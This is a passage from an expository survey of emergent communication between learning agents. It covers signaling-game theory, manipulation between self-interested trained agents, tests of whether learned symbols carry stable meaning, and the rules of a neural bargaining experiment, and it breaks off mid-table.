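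Noukhovitch and colleagues tried seven values of b, from 0 to 180 in steps of 30. Each agent was a small network that minimized only its own loss. For each b, the researchers tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the speed of learning and the number of available symbols. They averaged each combination's results over five runs and reported the combination with the lowest total loss.

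The lowest total rose with b. At moderate levels of conflict it stayed below 180, so the symbols carried information. At about 120 degrees, the agents communicated erratically and transferred a negligible amount of information. At 180 degrees, they settled on uninformative messages after some early instability. Even at b = 0 the agents fell short of a perfect score, which Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute to the limited number of symbols and to unstable training.

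Since these are the best results out of 100, they show that standard methods can train self-interested networks to communicate, but not how often they will succeed. The total loss is also an imperfect measure of information. An angle's distances from two targets b degrees apart add up to at least b, so the total cannot fall below b even with perfect messages. At b = 120, perfect information could reduce the total only from 180 degrees to 120. The networks achieved almost none of that reduction, so information was lost there, but at lower values of b, part of the rise in total loss comes from the rising minimum.

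Noukhovitch and colleagues' results match Crawford and Sobel's theory less closely than their paper suggests. In that theory, conflict limits how many messages an equilibrium can have. On a line, the sender's indifference at each cut makes every interval 4b longer than the one before. On the circle, where the receiver's target is ahead of the sender's, the same argument makes each interval 4b shorter than the one before. But following the intervals all the way round leads back to the first, which would have to be shorter than itself. So for any b above 0, this game has no informative equilibrium in which the receiver gives one fixed reply to each symbol, as these receivers do.

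For example, suppose b is 30 and the sender uses symbol 7 for targets around 100. The receiver learns to answer it with 130. That answer is ideal for a sender whose target is 130, so the sender starts using symbol 7 for targets around 130 and another symbol for those around 100. The receiver then moves its answer to 160, and the symbol's meaning keeps drifting round the circle.

Noukhovitch and colleagues did not work out the game's equilibria or track individual symbols in this way. They mention in a footnote that their agents generally did not converge on one policy, though their losses stayed low.

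### Communication and manipulation

Total loss can also be low when the result is very uneven. Noukhovitch and colleagues showed this by replacing the discrete symbols with continuous messages. The sender now chose the center and spread of a bell curve, and the game drew a number from that curve and passed it to the receiver. Total loss was lower with these numbers than with the symbols.

The individual losses, however, were very unequal at b = 120 and b = 150. The receiver landed almost exactly on its own target, which left the sender about b degrees from its target. The sender therefore lost about 120 or 150 degrees, when it would have lost only 90 by sending random numbers.

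The receiver could do this because the sender's messages still depended on its target. If a sender keeps to one rule, the receiver can learn which target goes with each message, add b to that target and reduce its loss to zero. To prevent this, the sender would have to scramble its messages or change its rule faster than the receiver could follow, and in these runs it did neither.

Noukhovitch and colleagues borrow a distinction from research on animal signals between communication, which benefits both parties, and manipulation, in which information passes but one party ends up worse off than with no communication at all. Either party can be the victim, since a sender can also mislead a receiver. In the circle game, an exchange counts as communication if both agents have an average loss below 90.

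Some one-sided results still pass this test. At b = 60, a receiver that always hits its own target leaves the sender with a loss of 60, which passes because it is below 90, even though it is twice the loss from an even split. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore also compare each agent's loss with b/2, the loss each would have if the receiver always chose the point halfway between the targets.

A message can be manipulative and still have a meaning. In the runs with numbers, the message depends reliably on the sender's target and the receiver uses it accordingly, which is all a symbol needs to be grounded. A researcher who shows that bargaining agents' symbols are grounded still has to find out who benefits from them.

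The distinction also affects how researchers choose which runs to report. Noukhovitch and colleagues propose picking the run with the lowest sum of squared losses, because squaring penalizes one large loss more than two moderate ones. Some invented results for b = 120 show the difference:

| Outcome | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 |
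| Receiver always hits its own target | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |
| Imprecise code, even split | 75 | 75 | 150 | 11,250 |
| Perfect code, even split | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |

The plain sum of the agents' losses ranks exploiting the sender equal to the perfect even split and above the imprecise one. The sum of squared losses ranks both even splits above exploitation. But it still ranks exploitation above no communication, so it can't replace checking that both agents gain. Noukhovitch and colleagues call it a heuristic and also recommend that check. They use it only to select runs, and each agent trains on its own loss.

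Numbers are not inherently more open to manipulation than symbols. Some runs with symbols also showed manipulation at high levels of conflict. When Noukhovitch and colleagues had the sender learn the logarithm of the bell curve's spread instead of the spread itself, manipulation became much rarer and the losses more even. They suspect that the original sender had trouble learning. If so, a technical detail with no bearing on the agents' incentives largely determined whether the receiver exploited the sender. It is therefore risky to infer from a single training setup that a game favors communication, manipulation or silence.

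### A sender that keeps exaggerating

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studied a learning sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. The state is one of 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and there are 21 messages. The receiver wants its action to equal the state, and the sender wants the action to exceed the state by b.

The sender uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate of how much each message earns in each state, and after every round it adjusts the estimate for the message it just sent. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random.

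The receiver doesn't have to learn, because it always has the sender's current rule. It chooses the average of the states that could have produced the message, weighted by how likely each is. It can't detect, though, whether a particular message was one of the sender's random experiments. Calvano and colleagues have in mind a platform such as Airbnb, whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts. The hosts may work out how the algorithm behaves faster than it changes.

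When both agents want the same thing, babbling doesn't last. Suppose the sender babbles, so the receiver always chooses 0.5. Then by chance the sender uses message 7 slightly more often when the state is 0.8, and the receiver starts answering it with a number slightly above 0.5. That answer is better for the sender in state 0.8, so it sends message 7 more often there, and the receiver moves its answer closer to 0.8. In low states message 7 now earns the sender less than the other messages do, so the sender stops using it there, which makes it a clearer sign of a high state.

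Calvano and colleagues prove that if the sender experiments little enough and its rule settles down, states that share a message are next to each other, the middle state has a message to itself, and neighboring groups of states differ in size by at most one. With 21 states, the least informative code that meets these conditions has, on each side of the middle, one state on its own and then groups of two, three and four. A receiver that gets the message for the top group, 0.85 to 1, chooses 0.925 and is never off by more than 0.075. Even this code achieves 98 percent of the improvement over babbling that a perfect code would bring. As the number of states grows, the guaranteed share approaches 100 percent.

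In simulations that started from babbling, the final share was between 98.0 and 99.5 percent. It never reached 100, even when the sender started with a perfect code, because random messages early in learning distort the code. If one message in ten is random, the receiver should answer the message for 0.10 with 0.14, because any state could have produced it. The receiver should answer the message for 0.05 with 0.095, which suits a sender in state 0.10 better. So the sender exaggerates toward the ends of the scale, and states there begin to share messages. Calvano and colleagues nearly always got a perfect code when they reduced the randomness of the sender's choices very slowly.

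This supports the emergence of shared meaning, but it depends on the ideal receiver, which responds correctly to the slightest pattern as soon as it appears. When both agents are learning, there is no such receiver. Even so, in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, a 2023 simulation study by Daniele Condorelli and Massimiliano Furlan that Calvano and colleagues cite, both agents learned and still exchanged substantial information.

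*When the sender wants a higher action than the receiver does*, the code never settles if b is above 0.025 and, again, experiments are rare enough. Calvano and colleagues first show that if the sender's rule settles at all, it settles close to an equilibrium. They then prove that, under these conditions, none of the game's equilibria is a stable outcome of learning.

Their simulations, at b = 0.1 and b = 0.2, show what it does instead. The highest states share a message, or a few messages, and this part of the code stays put. A sender in state 0.95 would like the receiver to choose 1.05, and no message gets an answer higher than the one it is already using. Below a certain cutoff, the code goes through a cycle that Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator. It works roughly like this at b = 0.1:

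1. At first each low state has its own message, and the receiver answers with the true state. A sender in state 0.30 wants 0.40, discovers by experiment that the message for 0.40 gets that answer, and starts using it.

2. The message now comes from both 0.30 and 0.40, so the receiver answers with 0.35. This is worse for a sender in state 0.40, which wants 0.50, so it moves on to a message that higher states use.

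3. Only state 0.30 is left using the message, and the receiver answers with 0.30. The exaggeration no longer works, so the sender has to move up again.

4. As every state moves up, the message that once belonged to the lowest state falls out of use, apart from rare random experiments. It now carries no information, so the receiver answers it with about 0.5. That is just what a sender in state 0.40 wants, so the sender adopts it there, and a message that used to mean "very low" now means "near the middle".

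The cycle then continues with the messages in new roles. At any moment the sender uses different messages for most low states, so a receiver that knows the current code can still infer the state fairly well. At each value of b, both agents did better on average over 1,000 runs than in the best equilibrium.

The margin is surprising, given how little communication the equilibria allow. With a continuous state, Crawford and Sobel's formula permits at most two messages at either value of b. At b = 0.2, the lower message would cover only the bottom tenth of the scale. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls this "a hard limit that no architecture can exceed". That is correct for equilibria, but the limit does not apply to a learner that never reaches one.

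The result again depends on a receiver that keeps up with every change. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver that lagged behind the sender would get less information, because the sender would be adjusting to outdated answers, and that communication might then collapse into babbling. Two bargaining networks that learn at similar speeds are closer to the case of a lagging receiver than to the simulations.

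Calvano and colleagues also gave the messages a natural meaning, so that the message 0.3 is the obvious way to report a state of 0.3. They either slightly penalized the sender for departing from this meaning or had some receivers take every message at face value. Learning followed the same general patterns, but the sender now favored the natural vocabulary. When codes are otherwise equally good, a slight connection to an existing meaning can be enough to determine which one the agents adopt.

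### Information without a settled code

The sender and receiver in Calvano and colleagues' game share some interests. In a zero-sum game they share none, and Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2014) point out in *Some dynamics of signaling games* that researchers who look only at equilibria would expect no information to pass between them. Elliott Wagner's *Deterministic Chaos and the Evolution of Meaning* (2012) showed that some information can pass, by applying the replicator dynamics to a game with completely opposed interests. The game has no equilibrium with informative signals, but the populations can keep changing chaotically forever without reaching an equilibrium, and their signals carry varying amounts of information as they do.

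Huttegger and colleagues call this a "Red Queen" chase. While the signals are informative, receivers can use them against the senders. This undermines the code, and the signals carry less information until another informative code develops.

In both Wagner's chase and the escalator, each side keeps adapting to the other and neither can stop. But the escalator is regular and leaves both agents better off than the best equilibrium would. Wagner's game is zero-sum, so one side can gain from information only at the other's expense, and no amount of information in the signals would count as communication by Noukhovitch and colleagues' test. Not every learner behaves this way, since Noukhovitch and colleagues' networks stopped sending information when b was 180.

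Signals can also carry information outside equilibrium in small populations. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game with two states in which the sender always prefers the same act, while the receiver wants to match the act to the state. In equilibrium the signals carry no information. But in a small population with rare mutations and strong selection, the agents signal perfectly 57 percent of the time. They move easily from babbling to perfect signaling because it raises the sender's average payoff from 0.48 to 0.88. A sender who then lies can get 1, but this gain is smaller, so agents are less likely to move away from honesty. The effect weakens as the population grows.

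Messages can therefore be informative without having stable meanings. On the escalator, someone who knew the current code could estimate the state from a message, but someone using the code from a few cycles earlier would often get it wrong. A researcher who combined messages from many cycles might find almost no connection between a low state and any particular message and conclude that the sender was babbling, while one who examined a single moment might conclude that the agents had a language. To find out whether bargaining agents' symbols have a stable meaning, a researcher has to measure how informative they are at one time and then check whether the same code still works later.

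## Tests of whether a symbol has a meaning

Peters and colleagues list about thirty measures of emergent language, and two measures can give opposite results for the same pair of agents. One reason is that most measures cover only one side of an exchange, either positive signaling by the sender or positive listening by the receiver. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) introduced these terms in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. They acknowledge that their definitions are very loose and that most agents with a communication channel will meet them to some degree, so researchers need to measure how much the agents signal and listen.

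### Reward and symbol counts

The simplest test is to give agents a channel and see whether their reward increases. This works well in the guessing game, where the agents only send and interpret messages. In games with other actions, Lowe and colleagues still treat a higher reward as strong evidence of communication, but they recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without. Closing the channel after training is a poor substitute, because a network that has always received messages may malfunction when it suddenly receives zeros, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Lazaridou and Baroni add that a channel adds network capacity, which may help agents learn even if they never communicate.

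A better control keeps the channel open but delivers the wrong message. *Draft-KV* (2026) does this with language models that pass each other internal numerical states instead of text. The receiving model answers a question with the message generated for that question, with one generated for a different question, or with none. The difference between the results with the right and the wrong message measures how much the content helps. Comparing the right message with no message also counts anything the receiver gains just from having the channel. In the fruit game, a researcher could give A a string that B had sent in another game.

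If reward doesn't rise, the agents may have had no use for a code, or they may have failed to find one. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, distinguished these explanations using simulated robots that shared a reward. In one task, two robots carried an object by fixed handles and succeeded 99.9 percent of the time without a channel, so a code could hardly help. In another, two robot arms handled an object and only one could see the target. They succeeded 49 percent of the time without a channel and 56 percent with a learned four-symbol code, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers programmed the sender to report the target with the same four symbols, success rose to 94 percent, which showed that four symbols were enough and the learners had failed to discover how to use them.

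Learning senders did much better, at 86 percent, when they started with a receiver already trained on the programmed code. Those runs also inherited movement skills and had twice as much training in total, so the receiver may not explain all of the improvement.

A programmed code would also be informative in the fruit game, but less conclusive. It could show that honest messages would raise the agents' combined reward, but not that a self-interested sender would keep sending them.

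Researchers also count how many different symbols an agent uses, or calculate the entropy of its messages:

H = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m)

The entropy of an agent's messages is −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m), where p(m) is the fraction of the time the agent sends message m. Four equally common symbols give an entropy of 2 bits, and a single symbol used every time gives 0. Entropy does not show whether the symbols mean anything. An agent that picks symbols at random has the highest possible entropy and one that always sends the same symbol has the lowest, but neither conveys anything. A large vocabulary may also consist of synonyms. Entropy is more useful for checking, for example, whether an agent has stopped using most of its symbols.

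### Whether messages depend on anything

Speaker consistency measures how much an agent's message reveals about its own next action. It is the mutual information between the two:

SC = Σ p(a, m) × log [p(a, m) ÷ (p(a) × p(m))]

The sum runs over every pair of an action a and a message m, and p(a, m) is the share of games in which they occur together. If actions and messages are unrelated, p(a, m) equals p(a) × p(m) for every pair, so every logarithm and the total are 0.

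Take a simplified fruit game in which the pool is mostly peppers half the time and mostly cherries the other half. Both agents see the pool. When it is mostly peppers, B sends 6 and asks for peppers. When it is mostly cherries, B sends 3 and asks for cherries.

| | B asks for peppers | B asks for cherries |
|---|---|---|
| B sends 6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B sends 3 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each message and each request has an overall probability of 1/2. The two combinations of message and request that occur each contribute ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼), or half a bit, so speaker consistency is 1 bit, the maximum possible with two actions. The calculation doesn't involve A, so the result would be the same if A's network had no connection to the channel.

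Speaker consistency can also be low when messages are informative, because a message may be about something other than the sender's next action. The most useful messages in the fruit game would probably be about private values. A researcher can test for such messages by replacing B's action in the formula with its value for peppers. With a limited number of games, even random messages will score slightly above 0, so the researcher also needs to calculate their score as a baseline.

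Context independence measures whether each concept has its own symbol. For each concept c, the researcher finds the message m* that most strongly indicates it, and then calculates

CI = average over concepts of p(m* | c) × p(c | m*)

The score is 1 if each concept always produces its own message and that message never occurs without the concept. Synonyms lower the score. If B sends 6 half the time and 7 the other half when it values peppers highly, and never sends either otherwise, that concept scores only 0.5, even though a listener could decode both symbols perfectly.

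Another test is to train a separate program, called a probe, to predict a hidden fact from the messages. Cao and colleagues used probes on their bargaining agents. In *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026), a probe identified an agent's situation from its symbols 58 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance and 100 percent for a code the researchers had designed. The learned symbols were therefore informative, but didn't match the researchers' categories.

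When some answers are more common than others, a probe's accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the most common one. In one of Chauhan and Bera's tasks, a flying observer sees which of four sectors contains a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. A probe that read the observer's symbols named the right sector 53.5 percent of the time. Always naming the most common sector would have been right 44.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for picking a sector at random.

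A successful probe shows only that the information is in the messages. The receiving agent may not use it, or may already have it from somewhere else.

### Whether the other agent responds

Instantaneous coordination uses the same formula as speaker consistency, with the other agent's next action in place of the sender's. It can miss an agent's use of messages when its response to them depends on the circumstances. In an example from Lowe and colleagues, agent 1 always announces its action truthfully and agent 2 makes the best reply. The payoffs are random, so the best reply to a given announcement is one action in half the games and the other action in the rest. Agent 2 relies on every message, but averaged over all games, its replies show no connection to the messages.

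The measure can also be positive when A is not listening. In the simplified fruit game, suppose A ignores the symbols and asks for cherries when the pool is mostly peppers and for peppers when it is mostly cherries. B's symbol then predicts A's request perfectly, and instantaneous coordination is 1 bit, because both depend on the pool. A positive score is therefore sufficient evidence of listening, as Lowe and colleagues classify it, only if nothing else that both agents can see explains the connection between symbol and request.

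The way to rule out a common cause is to change the message. Lowe and colleagues do this with a measure called the causal influence of communication, or CIC:

1. Set up a game and hold fixed everything the receiver sees except the message.

2. Give the receiver each possible message in turn, and record the probability p(a | m) of each action it might take next.

3. Weight each message by the probability p(m) that the sender would send it in this game, and calculate the mutual information between message and action.

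4. Repeat this for many games and average the results.

The formula for a single game is

CIC = Σ p(m) × p(a | m) × log [p(a | m) ÷ p(a)]

where p(a) is the receiver's average probability of taking action a, using the same weights. In the simplified fruit game, A asks for cherries from a pool of mostly peppers whether it receives a 6 or a 3. So p(a | m) equals p(a), the logarithm is 0 and causal influence is 0, while speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination are both a full bit.

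The weights in this formula can hide a receiver's sensitivity to messages when the sender is consistent. If B always sends 6 in a particular situation, 6 has a weight of 1 and every other message has a weight of 0. The score is then 0 even if A would have reacted strongly to a 3. Giving all messages equal weight avoids this.

Causal influence in this form also covers only one symbol and the receiver's next action. Ten symbols make 1,000 possible strings of three, and in bargaining a string might affect whether A accepts an offer several turns later. Lowe and colleagues suggest testing a sample of messages and following the receiver's behavior for longer. Peters and colleagues describe a related measure, message effect, which includes changes in the receiver's next message as well as its next action. (Researchers have also rewarded agents for influencing each other during training.)

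A receiver can respond strongly to a symbol without responding to its meaning. It might become more generous after any unfamiliar string, or react only to silence. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) proposes a stricter definition of listening, which counts how many alternative messages would have changed the receiver's action. A receiver that distinguishes only between silence and everything else scores 1 when it gets a symbol, because only silence would have changed its action.

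Measuring causal influence can also fail to detect a meaning that an agent understands. Peters and colleagues count an agent as listening even if it rejects a message after processing it. A bargaining agent might understand B's claim to want the strawberry but disbelieve it. It would then make the same proposals as if it had understood nothing, so causal influence would be 0.

### Signaling without listening

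Lowe and colleagues developed these ideas after finding agents that seemed to communicate but didn't. They trained pairs of neural networks on matrix games, in which each agent chooses an action and a table gives both agents' rewards for every combination of actions. Each agent had two, four or eight possible actions and four, six or ten possible messages. Both agents saw the whole table. One agent, picked at random, sent a message, the other replied, and then they acted at the same time. Each agent learned from its own reward using REINFORCE, which Cao and colleagues also used.

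When the rewards were the same in every round, the agents didn't learn to communicate. They settled on a fixed action or, in games of pure conflict, cycled between actions. Lowe and colleagues then drew new random rewards for every round, which made it harder for each agent to predict what the other would do. With this change, the agents appeared to communicate. In the games with two actions, speaker consistency was 0.187 for the agents' own messages and 0.001 for random ones, while context independence was 0.408 for their own messages and 0.137 for random ones. Plots of the agents' choices showed one of them clearly announcing its next action.

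To see whether the messages mattered, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents whose messages were useless. Each agent sent a message as before, but the other received a random one in its place. Speaker consistency hardly changed. The following results come from the end of training:

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled before delivery | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
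| No training of the message output | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for talking and acting | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The average reward in the games with two actions was also about the same, at 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones.

Measuring causal influence confirmed that the agents barely responded to messages. By the formula, a message with no effect should score 0, but Lowe and colleagues report a minimum of 1.386 for the games with two actions, which is the natural logarithm of 4, the number of messages. The minimums for the larger games, 1.792 and 2.303, are likewise the logarithms of 6 and 10. So the scores include a constant, and only the excess over it measures influence. The average score with two actions was 1.408, an excess of 0.022. The greatest possible influence on a choice between two actions is 0.693, the logarithm of 2. The score was within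 2 percent of the minimum in 89.3 percent of games with two actions, 97.9 percent with four and 99.9 percent with eight.

The misleading signals arose because each agent had a single network with one output for actions and another for messages. To choose good actions, the network had to learn internal features that distinguished situations calling for different actions. The message output used the same features, so it tended to produce different messages in those situations, even when its own settings were random and stayed fixed during training. With separate networks for talking and acting, speaker consistency almost disappeared in the games with two and eight actions. In the games with four actions, it fell by three-quarters but was still well above the 0.008 for random messages, so shared features may not explain all of the consistency.

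These accidental signals could still have been useful to the receiver. Lowe and colleagues tested this with probes that predicted an agent's action from the other agent's inputs, with and without the message. Leaving out the message made no significant difference, because the reward tables already contained the same information.

The experiment isn't evidence that self-interested agents can't communicate, because both agents could see everything relevant and a message could only reveal what its sender was about to do. Fruit-game agents have private values, so they have more to gain from messages. But if a bargaining network uses shared features to choose proposals and symbols, its symbols may match its proposals even if the other agent ignores them. Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern with a different learning method and agents that remembered the previous five rounds.

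### Whether a meaning lasts

A code that works only in certain circumstances can still score well on all these measures. A symbol's meaning might change between situations, during training, between training runs or with a new partner, and each possibility needs its own test.

To test whether a symbol keeps its meaning across situations, a researcher can check whether the context still affects the message once the relevant fact is known. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) requires the conditional mutual information between message and context, given that fact, to be below 0.01 bits, when each symbol could carry up to 2.81 bits. In the fruit game, this would mean that B's choice of symbol depends on its value for peppers and not on the turn. Some agents do choose symbols by turn. Cope and Schoots trained agents that sent the same sequence of symbols in every game, whatever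 they observed, so that symbol 4, for example, always came first.

An agent may also use a symbol differently as sender and receiver. Peters and colleagues describe a measure called within-agent divergence, which compares the actions that go with a symbol when the agent sends it and when it receives it. Inter-agent divergence compares two agents' responses to the same symbol. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) tests whether an agent understands the signals it produces, a property called interchangeability.

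Testing agents on unfamiliar inputs can show that a symbol never had its supposed meaning. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment by Diane Bouchacourt and Baroni in which agents learned the guessing game with photographs of about 500 kinds of object. The agents then did nearly as well with blobs of random noise. Their symbols can't have been words for dogs and cars, and the agents probably used them to compare simple visual properties of the two images.

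To test whether meanings stay stable over time, a researcher can save copies of the agents during training and check whether a late receiver understands an early sender. This would reveal a drifting code, like the escalator in Calvano and colleagues' simulations. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) similarly compares a pupil's language with its tutor's across generations. The timing of a test can change its result. Chauhan and Bera's agents in effect used a single symbol for the first 2 million training steps. A channel that looked like a failure, with 38 percent success, reached 98 percent by 13 million steps.

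Separate training runs should produce different codes, since conventions are arbitrary. If two codes differ only in which symbol stands for which meaning, a translation table will make them compatible. Chauhan and Bera tested this with 25 runs of the task in which an observer guides a ground vehicle, pairing each run's observer with every other run's vehicle for a total of 600 combinations. Agents from the same run succeeded 98 percent of the time, and agents from different runs 14.4 percent. The best single translation table for each pair recovered only 17 percent of the difference, which would raise success to about 29 percent. A shuffled table, which should have been useless, recovered 9 percent of the difference.

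The codes differed in more than their choice of symbols. They may have divided up the world differently, since the symbols combined information about the goal's sector and which way the vehicle should steer. Each code worked well between the agents that had learned it, but the agents did not arrive at the same set of meanings in every run.

Comparing the written rules of two codes isn't enough to establish that the codes are compatible. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, compared networks that had learned separately to balance a pole. The symbols were fixed labels for situations, not messages. Liu extracted a list of rules from each network, and on average 56 percent of the rules in any two lists appeared in both. Yet in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4 percent of the time, about what chance would produce.

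*A new partner* is a harder test, and it can measure two different abilities. Cope and Schoots used a game with three possible observations and five symbols. In the first three turns, a teacher and a student both see each observation once, and the teacher sends a symbol with each. The teacher then sees one of the observations again, hidden from the student, and sends a symbol. The student must use that symbol to identify the observation. Agents trained through self-play were always right when playing with themselves, but with strangers they were right only 39 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They had memorized a code and ignored the lesson at the start of each game.

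Cope and Schoots then shuffled the symbols at random in each training game, so that no fixed code could work. These agents were right 96 percent of the time with partners they had not trained with. Another method, which replaced 30 percent of the teacher's symbols with different ones during training, raised this to 98 percent. To confirm that students were learning the code during the game, the researchers paired them with an artificial teacher that used a random code. Students trained by either method followed it almost perfectly, while those from ordinary training did not.

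An agent's success with a stranger can mean that the two share a fixed code or that they can quickly establish a new one. Failure doesn't show that the symbols were meaningless between the original partners, who might have a private convention that no third agent understands.

### Structure and rules

A code can be stable and meaningful without resembling a human language. Many researchers test whether a code has parts that combine systematically, most often by measuring topographic similarity. For every pair of facts, they measure how much the facts differ and how much their messages differ, then calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of differences. The score is high if B sends 3 3 6 when peppers are worth 7, 3 3 7 when they are worth 8 and something quite different when they are worth 0.

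A code can have meaning and still get a low score. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) points out that synonyms and free word order lower the score even in a language with systematic parts. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) notes that even a perfect code can score below 1, so it reports scores as a fraction of what a perfect code would get on the same objects. A high score doesn't prove communication, because the calculation uses only the sender's messages.

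Other methods try to write out the rules of a code. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm that first groups messages by some property of the images they describe, such as the first shape. Within each group, it looks for positions in the message that always contain the same symbol. It then records positions that vary together as a combination. Finally, it discards any position that is the same in every group, since this can't distinguish one property from another.

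Vanderplaetse and colleagues tried the algorithm on ten senders and ten receivers that had learned a guessing game. One set of images showed two simple shapes in different arrangements. The algorithm found six to ten rules for each sender, depending on how the networks processed the images. In one version, the symbols in seven of the ten message positions never changed. The symbols in the other three gave some information about the shapes, including whether both were filled in, but none about their arrangement. This could help explain why receivers in that version found the right image only 24 percent of the time.

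The second set contained photographs of people, animals and round objects. Receivers were right about 95 percent of the time, but topographic similarity was close to zero. The algorithm found 12 to 25 rules per sender. For at least one sender, each rule linked a whole combination of symbols, with no reusable parts, to one property, such as skateboarding. Vanderplaetse and colleagues say that their method may work poorly on such codes. It also requires the researcher to list the properties in advance, and it can leave out a property that depends on another one.

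*Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need a symbol to be the same every time. Its algorithm, CSAR, calculates the mutual information between each short string and each possible meaning across a collection of messages. It picks the strongest pair, removes every instance of that pair from the collection and repeats this with what remains. In one guessing game, CSAR paired the strings 32 with "circle" and 7 7 with "not blue".

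To check CSAR, Boldt and Mortensen generated artificial languages whose rules they knew. The method recovered the rules much better than standard methods for matching words between languages. Most of its errors added or omitted one element of a correct pair. It did worst with small collections, overlapping strings and codes whose parts don't combine systematically. When they tried it on English image captions, it paired "woman" with "person". No method of this kind can find a meaning that the researcher left off the list of possible meanings.

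These dictionaries describe how senders use symbols, but showing that receivers understand them still requires changing the message. Building a dictionary also requires knowing the facts behind each message. *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (2025) considers an observer who doesn't know them all, and finds that the observer has to assume the agents are acting rationally. Even then, several codes may fit the same behavior. Bargaining makes this worse because a rational agent may have reason to mislead, so the observer can't tell whether 6 means "I value peppers" or is a bluff that B uses when it doesn't value them.

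### What a claim of grounded symbols has to pass

Suppose a researcher claims that 6 means "I value peppers highly" in the fruit game. To count as grounded, the symbol would have to pass three tests:

1. In games that the researcher didn't use to work out the code, a 6 from B predicts a high value for peppers. It improves on a prediction from the pool and the proposals alone, since B's proposals also reveal what it wants.

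2. Raising B's value for peppers, with everything else unchanged, makes B more likely to send 6.

3. Replacing a 6 with another symbol changes A's later proposals or decisions in a way that fits the meaning, for example by making A offer B fewer peppers. The researcher holds A's values, the pool and the earlier proposals fixed.

A meaning is stable only if the same three results hold on early and late turns and with the code from an earlier stage of training. For the meaning to be shared in both directions, they also have to hold when A sends the 6 and B receives it. Researchers have to test the agents with partners they didn't train with only if the claim is that the agents have a language for a whole community rather than for one pair.

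None of these results would show that the symbol is worth using. To show that, the researcher has to compare rewards when A receives B's actual strings with rewards when A receives strings from other games, and check that both agents do better than they would without communication.

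## The first bargaining experiment with neural networks

Cao and colleagues at DeepMind adapted the fruit game from a negotiation task by Lewis and colleagues (2017), who had collected bargaining sessions between people online. The 2017 work is unrelated to David Lewis's signaling games.

### The rules

At the start of each game, the computer draws a pool with between 0 and 5 of each kind of fruit. For each agent, it also draws a value for one pepper, one cherry and one strawberry. These values are whole numbers from 0 to 10, and at least one of the three must be above 0. Both agents see the pool, but each sees only its own values.

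Agent A acts on odd turns and agent B on even ones, and each either accepts the other's latest proposal or makes a new one. A proposal lists how many of each fruit the proposer wants, and the rest goes to the other agent. If B accepts A's proposal p from a pool i, the payoffs are:

A: u_A · p

B: u_B · (i − p)

Here u_A and u_B are the agents' lists of values, and the dot means multiplying each quantity by its value and adding the results. Both agents get 0 if one accepts a proposal that asks for more fruit than the pool holds, or if they run out of turns.

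Cao and colleagues first set the limit at ten turns. This gave A an advantage, because A could wait until turn 9 and then demand nearly everything. On turn 10, B had to accept or get nothing, because A had no turn left to accept a counteroffer. Economists call this an ultimatum game. To prevent it, the researchers drew each game's limit at random, between 4 and 10 turns with a mean of about 7.

The experiment had four settings, in which the agents could see each other's proposals, symbols, both, or neither. To close a channel, the researchers replaced every message in it with the same dummy symbol. When the proposal channel was closed, each agent still entered a proposal on its turn, but the other agent had to decide whether to accept it without seeing it. If that agent accepted, the computer divided the fruit according to the hidden proposal.

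### The networks and their training

On each turn, an agent's network receives the pool and its own values, the other agent's last string, and the other agent's last proposal. Three small networks for reading sequences process these inputs separately, and a further layer combines the results into a single list of numbers, the hidden state. Three outputs then use that hidden state:

- The first gives the probability of accepting the other agent's proposal.
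- The second produces the message, one symbol at a time.
- The third chooses a number from 0 to 5 for each kind of fruit.

The network has separate tables for interpreting numbers and symbols, so a 3 in a message has no built-in connection with three peppers.

These inputs do not show which turn it is or what happened before the other agent's last move, so an agent can keep track of the game only through the messages or proposals it receives.

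The researchers trained the agents with REINFORCE on 500,000 batches of 128 games, or 64 million games in all. They set aside 640 games for testing and repeated the training 20 times from different random starting points. The agents could hardly have memorized the answers, since there are about 380 million combinations of pool and values. During tests, the agents always took the action to which their networks assigned the highest probability.

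The fruit's value varied greatly between games, so Cao and colleagues converted rewards into fractions. They divided a self-interested agent's reward by what the whole pool was worth to that agent. For a prosocial pair, they divided the pair's reward by the highest total the two could have reached, which meant giving each fruit to whichever agent valued it more. They also used this second fraction, the joint reward, to compare the two kinds of agent.

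### Bargaining with visible proposals

Cao and colleagues print one negotiation between self-interested agents who could see each other's proposals but had no symbols. The pool held five peppers, five cherries and one strawberry. A valued them at 8, 7 and 1, and B at 8, 3 and 2. Applying the payoff rule to each proposal gives what the agents would have earned if the other had accepted it:

| Turn | Proposer | Peppers, cherries, strawberries requested | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
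|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 4, 2, 0 | 30 | 38 | 68 |
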